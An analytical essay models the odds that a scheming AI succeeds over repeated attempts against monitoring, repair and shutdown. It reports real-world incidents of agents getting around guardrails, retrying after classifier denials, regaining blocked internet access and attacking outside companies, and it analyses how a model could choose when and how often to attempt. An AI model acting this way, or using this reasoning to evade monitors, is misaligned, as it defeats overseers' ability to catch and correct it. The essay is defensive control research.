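# How many attempts a misaligned AI model gets: detection, repair and unpredictable oversight

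## The overseer, the model and what counts as an attempt

Developers of large AI models increasingly run them as agents, which write code, handle files and operate other software without a person approving each step. Some safety researchers fear that such a model could pursue goals its developer would reject and deliberately hide this. They call a model that does so a *scheming model*. The *overseer* means the people and tools that check a model's behaviour and can restrict, retrain or withdraw it.

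A scheming model that tries something harmful and fails may be able to try again, in which case the number of tries matters as much as the chance that any one succeeds. If safeguards catch 99% of harmful actions and the rest succeed, the model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, according to *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. That figure assumes the overseer changes nothing, however often it catches the model. A real overseer could fix the weakness, start checking at times the model cannot predict, or switch the model off.

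### Whether any model is scheming

Developers guard against scheming, but their 2026 reports have not established that their deployed models do it. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind placed its models in simulated working environments and saw misbehaviour in about 2–3% of scenarios. It concluded that the models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned", though the right prompt can push them into sophisticated scheming. In one scenario, a model was summarising a budget that recommended replacing it. Deleting one sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. That looks more like a reaction to wording than a standing hidden goal. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody can prevent models from ever encountering such sentences.

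The other large developers report similar results. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 found no evidence of covert misalignment, according to a reader's summary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic nonetheless now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because, according to the August report, recent incidents have left it less certain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that mostly instructed it to do so.

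*Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports scheming outside the laboratory, but it uses the word for any covert misalignment. Its example is coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Those agents were trying to complete the task they had been given. The rest of this analysis is about a hypothetical model with a lasting aim of its own, which would be a more serious opponent.

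### What the overseer can do

Google DeepMind has published a plan that treats its own AI agents as potential rogue insiders. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes about fifteen measures. The overseer can limit which tools and data an agent can use, and can vary those limits by task, so an agent given access to a database for one task may lose it a few minutes later. The overseer can also monitor what the agent does, refer suspicious cases to a person and cut off access.

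The overseer lacks the resources to check everything closely, so it relies partly on *audits*, or *inspections*, which are resource-intensive checks of selected behaviour that can reveal a harmful action. A *repair* is a change the overseer makes after a failed attempt that lowers the chance of the next one. Anthropic, for example, made changes after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, although the incidents were not proven to be scheming. It introduced more thorough monitoring, hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and set conditions for outside partners. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so some of these changes go further than the original fault required.

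A defence can also depend on a secret, such as a randomly chosen setting that the model does not know. *Re-randomisation* means replacing that setting with a new random one, so that what the model has learned about the old one no longer helps it.

The bluntest response is to stop using the model. Redwood Research wants developers to promise this in advance, because many people will have a stake in keeping the model running when the time comes to stop, and customers may hold contracts that penalise downtime. A developer that has written an exception into those contracts can act quickly.

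### Four ways an attempt can end

An *attempt* is one harmful action that could succeed, fail unnoticed or be caught. A model's *attempt budget* is the number of attempts it can make before the overseer stops it or its chances run out. Success needs dividing further, because the overseer may see the harm at once or discover it only later. That gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Harm | What the overseer can do |
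|---|---|---|
| Success, seen at once | Done | Respond, if the harm leaves it able to |
| Failure, caught | Prevented | Repair, investigate or shut down |
| Failure, unnoticed | Prevented | Nothing, since it knows of nothing |
| Success, discovered later | Done, perhaps still growing | Undo what it can, then repair |

Catching a failure is the best of these outcomes for the overseer, but an alarm alone doesn't count as a catch. Redwood Research counts a model as caught only when the overseer can identify situations in which that same model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it weren't looking for chances to do so. Reaching that level of confidence could take a huge investigation, perhaps with the system paused. Most alarms don't meet this standard. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind has run a prototype monitor over about a million coding tasks, and that most of the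 events it flagged came from agents that misread an instruction or were too eager to finish the job. Even when an alarm does meet the standard, some doubt about motive remains, because a model might do something deliberately harmful for reasons other than scheming.

Failed attempts can go unnoticed for mundane reasons. An attempt that needs several copies of the model may fail because one copy does not continue, or a safeguard may block an action without raising an alert. Suppose the overseer makes the model redo any output that looks mildly suspicious, but sends only the very suspicious ones to a human auditor. An attempt that falls between the two thresholds does no harm, but the overseer doesn't learn about it. The model has used up an attempt, but the weakness it tried to exploit remains, so its next attempt has the same chance of success. If the overseer has kept records, it can sometimes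 find the missed attempt later by running a better monitor over them.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses as a comparison, is an example of late discovery. The cars passed their tests, and the cheating was discovered when they were already on the road. The value of a late discovery depends on what the overseer can still undo. Engineers can remove a deliberate flaw from a program if they find it before anyone exploits it, but they cannot recall a copy of the model that has already left their systems.

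Researchers also try to count these outcomes in a *control evaluation*, a test of whether safeguards would hold if the model were working against them. Redwood Research gives an invented example in which a stand-in attacker plays the scheming model. The safeguards catch it before deployment in 30% of runs and during deployment in 60%. In 9.5% it neither succeeds nor gets caught, and in 0.5% it escapes. Redwood counts only the escapes against the safeguards, because it treats a catch as a win even though the catch proves the model dangerous. This scoring is sensible, provided that the developer would act on a catch.

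### One decisive action, or many small ones

Some harms take only one successful action, or a handful, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer or destroying a critical system. Other harms build up over time. A model could do slightly worse safety research than it is able to, week after week, or gradually gain influence. Google DeepMind's plan lists sabotage of work among the threats it addresses, and Kahn notes that the plan counts the persuasive form, in which a model presents flawed results and hides the flaws, among the hardest to detect.

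Gradual harm gives the overseer more chances to notice it, but each provides weaker evidence, because a single poor experiment looks like a mistake. Redwood Research thinks an overseer can probably ensure that a model cannot escape without doing something plainly deliberate. It is less sure that any single act of gradual harm would reveal the model's intent, though it expects that the acts taken together could in principle do so.

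The attempt budget also means something different when one success is enough than when harm has to accumulate. In the first case, ninety-nine failures don't set the model back unless somebody notices them. In the second, the model needs a long run of successes, so an overseer who steps in halfway prevents much of the damage.

### What each side stands to lose

People who worry about AI takeover often say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* applies the phrase to the first moment when an AI system, or a group of them, could disempower all humans if it tried. Nobody could learn from a failure at that point. Carlsmith adds that this alone need not be alarming. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because someone could have poisoned it, but people drink without worrying because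 the chance is tiny. But if a failure must never happen, the overseer has to prevent it on every try, not only the first, which is hard when the model has a large attempt budget.

The Redwood Research essay's main contribution is to point out that the model is under similar pressure. If the overseer catches one attempt, the model may lose all its later chances, so its first serious try is critical for it too. The loss is so large because copies of a model are alike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research contrasted them with Google's employees, of whom probably fewer than 1% are spies. If one employee proposes something sensitive, a second can review it and is probably honest. Copies of a model are probably either all scheming or all not scheming, so catching one can expose them all. Until then, their similarity hurts the overseer, because a second copy is a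 poor reviewer of the first.

Both halves of this asymmetry have limits. Detection only hurts the model if the overseer acts on it. It might also lead to further attempts. Carlsmith points out that when one AI agent makes an attempt, others may decide to make one too, partly because they would be worse off if it were caught. Redwood says its proposals for using a caught attempt require people to understand what the AI did, so they would not work on a vastly superhuman AI.

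People also disagree about how far lessons from survivable failures carry over to the decisive case. The dispute recurs throughout the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay on problems that allow only one try. Hardly anyone there denies that people can learn something from experiments, but Yudkowsky's defenders question whether they can learn enough, given that a much more capable system may fail in ways that earlier ones never showed. No general argument settles this, because the answer depends on how closely the caught attempts resemble the decisive one.

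### Odds, independence and deliberate randomness

The probability of success per attempt is the share of attempts that would succeed if the model could make the same one many times under the same conditions. Attempts are *independent* if the result of one does not change the odds of the next, as with coin tosses. Assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple, but the assumption is often false. A monitor with a blind spot will probably miss the same thing twice, and a repair made after one attempt is meant to lower the next one's odds of success.

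Kovařík and colleagues show how much can depend on a further assumption, that the model misbehaves at a fixed rate. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 real tasks only if it never writes deliberately insecure code in testing. The company initially thinks the model is equally likely to be misaligned or not. If a misaligned model wrote such code on 1% of tasks, independently each time, it would almost never pass, so after a clean set of tests the odds that the model is misaligned would be below 1 in 20,000.

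Now let the model choose its rate, *p*. Assume that it cannot tell tests from real tasks and gains only from insecure code it writes after release. A high *p* gets it caught in testing, while a *p* near zero gains it little. Its expected gain is the chance of passing every test multiplied by the number of flaws it then plants:

(1 − *p*)^1,000 × 10,000*p*

This is largest when *p* is 1/1,001, or about once in a thousand tasks. At that rate, the model has about a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants ten flaws on average. When the tests find nothing, there is still a roughly 27% chance that the company's model is misaligned, though the same tests looked conclusive in the earlier case. They are still worth running, because they catch the misaligned model more often than not and force it to behave well on nearly every task.

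This model chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. Kovařík and colleagues say the analysis applies to any model that behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, even if it has no desires and does not understand probability. Their example is deliberately simple, and it fails if the model can recognise a test or can do harm that the company would not recognise as harm. In the second case, more tests of the same kind would not help.

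An overseer can play a mixed strategy too, by choosing at random which of the model's actions to audit. It can keep the audit probabilities secret or make a *commitment*, which means announcing them and keeping to them. A model facing an announced audit rate of one in twenty can calculate its risk on each action, but it cannot predict which actions will be audited.

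## Repeated attempts against an overseer that does not change

An overseer that repairs nothing and never varies its checks gives the model the same odds on every attempt. Few developers would be that passive, but the case needs only a little algebra and provides a baseline for judging other things an overseer might do. It also shows that a model that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually only if nobody ever catches it.

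### No detection

Call the chance that one attempt succeeds *p*. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The model therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 2%, the model has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and an 87% chance within a hundred. The chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt.

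When *p* is small, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds depends almost entirely on the product of *k* and *p*. The model has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once whether it makes a hundred attempts at 1% each or a thousand at 0.1% each. An overseer that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore gains almost nothing if the model then makes ten times as many attempts.

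### Detection that stops the model

Suppose now that the overseer catches some of the failures, and that it withdraws the model for good the first time it does so. Let *c* be the chance that the overseer catches any given attempt before it does harm. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, ends in a catch with probability *c*, or fails unnoticed with the remaining probability, 1 − *p* − *c*. Only an unnoticed failure leads to another attempt. To succeed on its third attempt, for example, the model needs two unnoticed failures followed by a success, which has probability (1 − *p* − *c*)^2 × *p*. Adding up the corresponding terms for every possible attempt gives the model's chance of ever succeeding:

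*p* / (*p* + *c*)

With *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%, this is 17%. If *c* rises to 50%, it is 4%.

The unnoticed failures no longer appear in the formula. The same is true of a bet in which a player rolls two dice until the total is 4, which wins, or 7, which loses. Three combinations make 4 and six make 7, so the player wins one time in three. Other totals only make the bet last longer. Redwood Research's *Win/continue/lose scenarios and execute/replace/audit protocols* applies the same ratio to AI. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of getting the model shut down, the model eventually succeeds one time in three.

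If *p* and *c* are constant, unnoticed failures don't change the model's chance of success. After fifty of them, it is still 17%.

The game ends on any given attempt with probability *p* + *c*, so on average it lasts 1/(*p* + *c*) attempts. That is about eight when *c* is 10% and about two when *c* is 50%. If the model has a budget of only *k* attempts, perhaps because its developer will replace it in six months, its chance of success becomes

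*p* / (*p* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *c*)^*k*]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the game ends within *k* attempts. For a model whose attempts each succeed with probability 2%, the formula gives these chances of ever succeeding:

| Chance of a catch per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
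| 10% | 2% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Without detection, a model with a hundred attempts is nearly five times as likely to succeed as a model with ten. When *c* is 10%, the extra ninety attempts raise its chance only from 12% to 17%, because the overseer will probably have stopped it before it can use them. Once the budget is several times larger than 1/(*p* + *c*), the chance of success depends on the ratio of *p* to *c* and hardly at all on the size of the budget.

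The limit on attempts still matters when both chances are tiny. If *p* is 0.1% and *c* is 1%, the game without a limit lasts about ninety attempts on average, and the model succeeds 9% of the time. With only ten attempts, it succeeds just under 1% of the time.

The ratio also lets an overseer compare prevention with detection. Suppose *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%. The overseer could add a filter that silently blocks half of the attempts that would have worked, or it could double its chance of catching an attempt. Either change cuts the model's chance of ever succeeding to 9%. Doubling *c* also ends the game in about half as many attempts, which helps if failed attempts also do damage.

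The model has some influence over both *p* and *c*, as it had over its rate of misbehaviour in the example from Kovařík and colleagues. A model that can choose when to make an attempt will prefer times when *p* is high relative to *c*. An overseer should therefore do this calculation with the highest ratio of *p* to *c* that the model can find, which may be much higher than the average.

### What a catch has to stop

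Suppose a filter blocks 98% of harmful actions. If the model can carry on after each block, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. If the overseer instead withdraws the model after the first block, its chance with the same filter is 2%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an automatic mode in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden) denies dangerous actions, tells the agent why and lets it continue. After three denials in a row, it asks the user to step in. This is a sensible way to treat an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it is less reassuring when the agent is persistent. Anthropic tested the classifier on records of incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during what their instructions described as a simulation. After a denial, the model Claude Mythos 5 often tried something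 similar, and the classifier denied that too. Anthropic expects that the classifier would broadly have stopped the model, but it ran too few tests to know how often a retry would get through.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its own evaluations. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

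Even ending the task may not stop the attempts, because the developer can start the same model on another task within seconds. If every block ends one session and a new session follows, the model gets one attempt per session, and its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred sessions is again 87%. The alert matters more than the block here, because a person who understands what happened can restrict the model everywhere.

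This makes *c* smaller than the detection rate a developer might quote for its monitor. If a monitor flags half of all attempts, reviewers recognise 40% of the flagged attempts as real, and the developer stops the model in half of the recognised cases, *c* is only 10%.

### Detection that comes late

The overseer may also catch an attempt but take some time to act. Suppose the model can make *d* further attempts between the one that gives it away and the moment the overseer stops it. To keep the model from ever succeeding, the overseer now needs the first catch to come before any success, which has probability *c*/(*p* + *c*), and then needs all *d* extra attempts to fail. The model's chance of ever succeeding is

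1 − [*c* / (*p* + *c*)] × (1 − *p*)^*d*

With *p* at 2% again and no limit on the budget, the delay has a large effect:

| Chance of a catch per attempt | No delay | 10 further attempts | 50 further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 32% | 70% |
| 50% | 4% | 21% | 65% |
| 98% (every failure) | 2% | 20% | 64% |

An overseer that catches every failure, but only ten attempts later, does slightly worse than one that catches a tenth of attempts and stops the model immediately. Better detection cannot make up for a long delay, because the model can still succeed during the delay.

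A half-hour delay in review can be harmless or very dangerous, depending on how many attempts fit into it. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its completion, IT Brief Australia reports. For a model that makes one attempt a week, that is practically immediate. But Buck Shlegeris, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, described a future company running 100,000 copies of its newest model, each about 15 times as fast as a person. In half an hour, each copy could do most of a person's working day. The 30 minutes also start only when the session ends, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

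Those incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and by the next day it had found all three among 141,006 test runs. In one incident, four separate runs had attacked the same company. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A fourth incident, from January, was found only in August because the first search had missed a set of records.

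Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only checked a sample of the records afterwards. Its models also did not try to hide what they were doing. A scheming model would try to hide its attempts, so they could take longer to find.

### Attempts that share the same odds

So far, the attempts have been independent. In practice, the overseer doesn't know *p*, and this alone means that they no longer are. Suppose there is an even chance that the safeguards have a certain weakness. If they do, each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and if they don't, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only 49%, compared with 87% when *p* is known to be 2%. If the weakness exists, the model almost certainly succeeds within a hundred attempts, but if it doesn't, more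 attempts don't help. Each failure therefore makes it slightly more likely that the weakness doesn't exist and that the next attempt will fail too.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which is about language models making repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty, gives the general formula:

1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*]

Here E is the average over all possible values of *p*. If the model gets more than one attempt, spreading those values out around the same average lowers the chance of success.

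*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of language models making repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and of attackers repeatedly trying to make models comply with 159 harmful requests. On any single problem or request, the chance of having had no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems or requests, that chance usually fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few had such a low *p* that they were likely to remain without a success even after many attempts. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception because the attackers succeeded on every request within the attempts they had, which left no hard cases to slow the average.

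The difference grows with the number of attempts. If *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 4%, the chance that a thousand attempts all fail is 2.5%, compared with less than two in a billion if *p* is fixed at 2%.

Tests of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack got past the model's safeguards in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Results for the later Opus 4.6 differed so much between two environments that an average would be misleading. VentureBeat reports that an attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment,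 but that in a system with a graphical interface and no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200.

These attackers were people outside the system, but the lesson about averages also applies to scheming models. It is only partly comforting, because although a 49% chance of disaster is better than 87%, an overseer whose safeguards have the weakness faces a 98% chance and may have no way of knowing it.

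Attempts within one long session can also be correlated. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model identified its target as a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within twenty stretches. If the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that continues past one stretch might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

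### Copies of one model

Copies of a model share the same weights, so in similar situations they tend to see the same opportunities and make the same mistakes. In all four runs that attacked the same company, the model had confused it with the fictional target of the exercise. Anthropic built a simulation based on the incidents and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. The model did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, but the automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour.

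Even models from different companies are not fully independent of one another. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that unsanctioned attacks like those Mythos 5 attempted in a British government test are frequent across several models and developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. These results suggest that a hundred copies of a model get far fewer than a hundred independent chances, although wrong answers to test questions are not the same as failed attacks.

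Similarity between copies helps the overseer by making it less likely that any of them succeeds. If a hundred copies all try the same thing against the same safeguard, and either all succeed or all fail, they have in effect made one attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 2%, instead of the 87% it would be if their attempts were independent. Real copies will fall somewhere in between, because success also depends on luck, such as whether a reviewer happens to be paying attention.

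The effect on detection is less favourable. A single catch can stop every copy, but a monitor that misses one copy's attempt will probably miss the next copy's as well. A *c* of 10% could mean that the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, which leaves the model with a 17% chance of ever succeeding. It could also mean that the monitor always catches one kind of attempt in ten and misses the other nine. If a hundred attempts are all of one kind, chosen at random, the model's chance of succeeding is then 78%. Detection rates do vary widely in practice. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of the model's actions during one incident and about 1% in another.

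Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches some attempts that the first misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attempts. AI monitors may be moving towards the second case. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

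## Repair after a failed attempt

An overseer that catches a failed attempt can fix the weakness behind it and let the model keep working. Developers often prefer this to withdrawing the model, because they need it and most misbehaviour looks like a mistake. The model then gets further attempts, but each should be harder than the last. How safe this is depends on how quickly the model's chance of success falls with each repair and on how many failures the overseer notices.

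### How fast the odds have to fall

Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *p*₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. The chance that the first *k* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ)

Suppose the model has unlimited attempts and no single attempt is sure to work. Then it is certain to succeed eventually if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the model may never succeed.

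Consider first the case where the sum is unlimited. Since 1 − *x* is at most e^(−*x*) for any number *x*, where e is about 2.718, the chance that the first *k* attempts all fail is at most e^(−(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)). This bound shrinks towards zero as the sum grows, so the chance that the model keeps failing for ever is zero.

If the sum is finite, then from some attempt onwards the remaining chances of success add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of these attempts succeeds is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the model has a better than even chance of failing at all of them. It also has some chance of failing at every earlier attempt, because there are finitely many of them and none is sure to work. Multiplying these two chances of failure gives a chance above zero that the model never succeeds.

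The same inequalities imply that if the chances add up to *S*, the model's chance of ever succeeding is at least 1 − e^(−*S*) and at most *S*.

Suppose the first attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and the overseer halves the chance after every failure. The chances of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on add up to 4%, and the model's chance of ever succeeding is just under that. If each repair removes only a tenth of the remaining chance, the sum is 20% and the model eventually succeeds 18% of the time. If repairs become less and less effective, so that attempt number *i* has a chance of 2%/*i*, the chances still fall towards zero, but their sum grows without limit and the model is certain to succeed eventually.

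| Chance of success after each failure | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth | 12% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Halves | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Is 2%/*i* on attempt *i* | 6% | 10% | 14% | 100% |

The 100% at the end of the last row is much less alarming than it looks, because the model would need about 600 trillion attempts to have an even chance of success. For nearly 13,000 attempts, the overseer is better off with these fading repairs than with the steady 10% cut, although only the steady cut caps the model's eventual chance of success. In practice, the risk depends on how large the sum becomes within the model's attempt budget.

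A more serious problem is that repairs may be unable to reduce the model's chance of success below some minimum. Suppose the overseer halves the chance after each failure but can never get it below 0.1%, perhaps because every system contains a few weaknesses that nobody has found. The model's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is then 64%, compared with 4% if the halving continued.

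### Failures that nobody notices

The overseer can make repairs only after failures it notices. Suppose it notices one failure in ten, at random, and each time halves the model's chance of success on later attempts. Let *f*(*p*) be the model's chance of ever succeeding when its next attempt has chance *p* of success.

That attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, nine times in ten the overseer notices nothing, and the model is back where it started, with a chance *f*(*p*) of ever succeeding. One time in ten the overseer makes a repair, and the model's chance becomes *f*(*p*/2). Putting these together gives

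*f*(*p*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)[0.9 *f*(*p*) + 0.1 *f*(*p*/2)]

Because *f*(*p*) appears on both sides, it helps to collect the terms:

*f*(*p*) = [*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) *f*(*p*/2)] / (0.1 + 0.9*p*)

We can compute *f*(*p*) by starting from a value of *p* so small that *f*(*p*) is practically zero, then repeatedly doubling *p* and applying the formula. At *p* = 2%, *f*(*p*) is 32%, eight times the figure for an overseer that notices every failure. It is higher because a repair comes only about once in every ten failures. The model therefore makes about ten attempts at each level of difficulty instead of one, and its chances add up to roughly 40% instead of 4%.

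Much of the danger comes before the first repair, when the model has a 17% chance of succeeding that even a perfect repair would come too late to change. If each repair cut an attempt's chance of success by 90% instead of half, the model's chance of ever succeeding would fall from 32% to 19%. Noticing a fifth of failures instead of a tenth would lower it slightly further, to 18%, even with repairs that only halve an attempt's chance of success. If the overseer noticed only 1% of failures, the model's chance of ever succeeding would be 93%.

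Searching old records can raise the share of failures that an overseer notices. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not missed many similar cases, although a Claude reviewer may share some blind spots with the Claude models it reviewed.

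### A model that learns too

The model can also learn from its failures. Suppose that what it learns from each failure multiplies its next chance of success by 1.1, while the overseer notices every failure and makes a repair that halves the chance. Each failure then multiplies the chance by 1.1 × 0.5, or 0.55. The model's chance of ever succeeding is 4.4%, barely higher than if it learned nothing.

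If the repair removes only a tenth of the chance, the multiplier is 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. The chances still have a finite sum, but it is 200% instead of 20%, and the model eventually succeeds 87% of the time instead of 18%. If the model gained 12% from each failure, with the same repair, the multiplier would be just above 1 and eventual success would be certain. Repair that outpaces the model's gains keeps success from being certain, but if the difference is small, the model is still likely to succeed.

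Unnoticed failures favor the model, because only the model learns from them. If the overseer notices every failure and halves the model's chance of success each time, the model has to double that chance after each failure to keep it from falling. If the overseer notices only one failure in ten, the model needs to raise its chance by just 7.2% per failure, because ten such increases double it and cancel the overseer's one repair. The model can also wait for a better opportunity, which gives the overseer no failure to learn from.

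The overseer has a large advantage here because it can keep records for years, whereas a new session of a model normally starts with no knowledge of earlier sessions. But the advantage depends on sessions staying separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work independently but found ways to exchange notes, so that one could take up a problem where another had left off. For agents like these, the relevant measure is how fast the whole group learns.

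### Evidence from software flaws

How much each repair helps depends on how many weaknesses are left. Suppose a system has ten equally useful weaknesses, which together give the first attempt a 2% chance of success, and the overseer removes one after each failure. The chance falls to 1.8%, then 1.6%, and reaches zero after ten failures. The model's chance of ever succeeding is about 10%. If the first attempt still has a 2% chance but there are a hundred weaknesses, the chance of ever succeeding is 64%. With a thousand, it is nearly 100%, even though the overseer would eventually remove them all.

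Nobody knows how many weaknesses an AI developer's safeguards have. The closest comparison with a long record is software security, where people have been finding and repairing flaws in the same programs for decades. If repairs are leaving fewer flaws to find, people should find them less often as a program gets older.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in 1,391 flaws from an index run by NIST, the US standards agency, as it stood in May 2003. Four programs had enough known flaws to study separately: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline. Rescorla then grouped the flaws by the year they entered the code. Of the years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 had a clear downward trend.

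Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than saying the rate was constant. The fitted line sloped downwards for three of the four programs, but the data included only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, so even a real decline would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tried to answer Rescorla with better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and traced each flaw by hand to the version in which it first appeared. They counted 140 flaws from May 1998 to November 2005, 87 of which were already present in the first version they studied.

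They found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. OpenBSD publishes a new version about every six months. Its developers repaired 55 of the 87 old flaws during the first seven of these periods and 29 during the last seven. But the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years. Ozment had earlier estimated a faster decline from less data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but a note added to that paper refers readers to the later estimate.

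The other 53 flaws came with new code. One early update changed or added about 420,000 lines and introduced 14 flaws that people found before the study ended. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure as their old code improved, but the developers were not necessarily writing more secure code than before.

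These counts also depend on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter had no way to adjust for the number of people searching or their skill, so they could not tell how much harder flaws had become to find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for the Mozilla and Apache Tomcat projects, the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes could therefore mean that flaws are running out or that fewer people are working on them. Similarly, an AI developer could mistake a drop in alerts for proof of better safeguards when the reviewers have moved on to other work.

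On balance, the software evidence suggests that repair reduces the number of weaknesses, but slowly, and mainly in parts of a system that stay the same. AI developers change a great deal at once when they release a new model or give agents new tools. It is therefore more realistic to assume that a misaligned model's chance of success stops falling at some minimum than that it keeps halving.

An AI developer has one advantage over the software makers Rescorla studied, which is that when it repairs its own servers, it can make the change everywhere before telling anyone about the flaw. When a software flaw is published, attackers learn about it before many users have installed the fix, and Rescorla thought this could cancel the benefit of finding it.

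### What developers changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's account of its July incident describes a repair that lasted only days. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the later response did not understand its significance. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident. It blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access. Over the next few days, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

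OpenAI had noticed a failure and repaired it, but this hardly reduced the chance of another attempt. The response team had dealt with faults in one service, but the same agents resumed the same evaluation, and they were good at finding other faults. OpenAI names the agents' efforts to cheat on assigned tasks as a primary cause, so this was not a clear case of scheming, but a scheming model would have at least as much reason to look for another way in.

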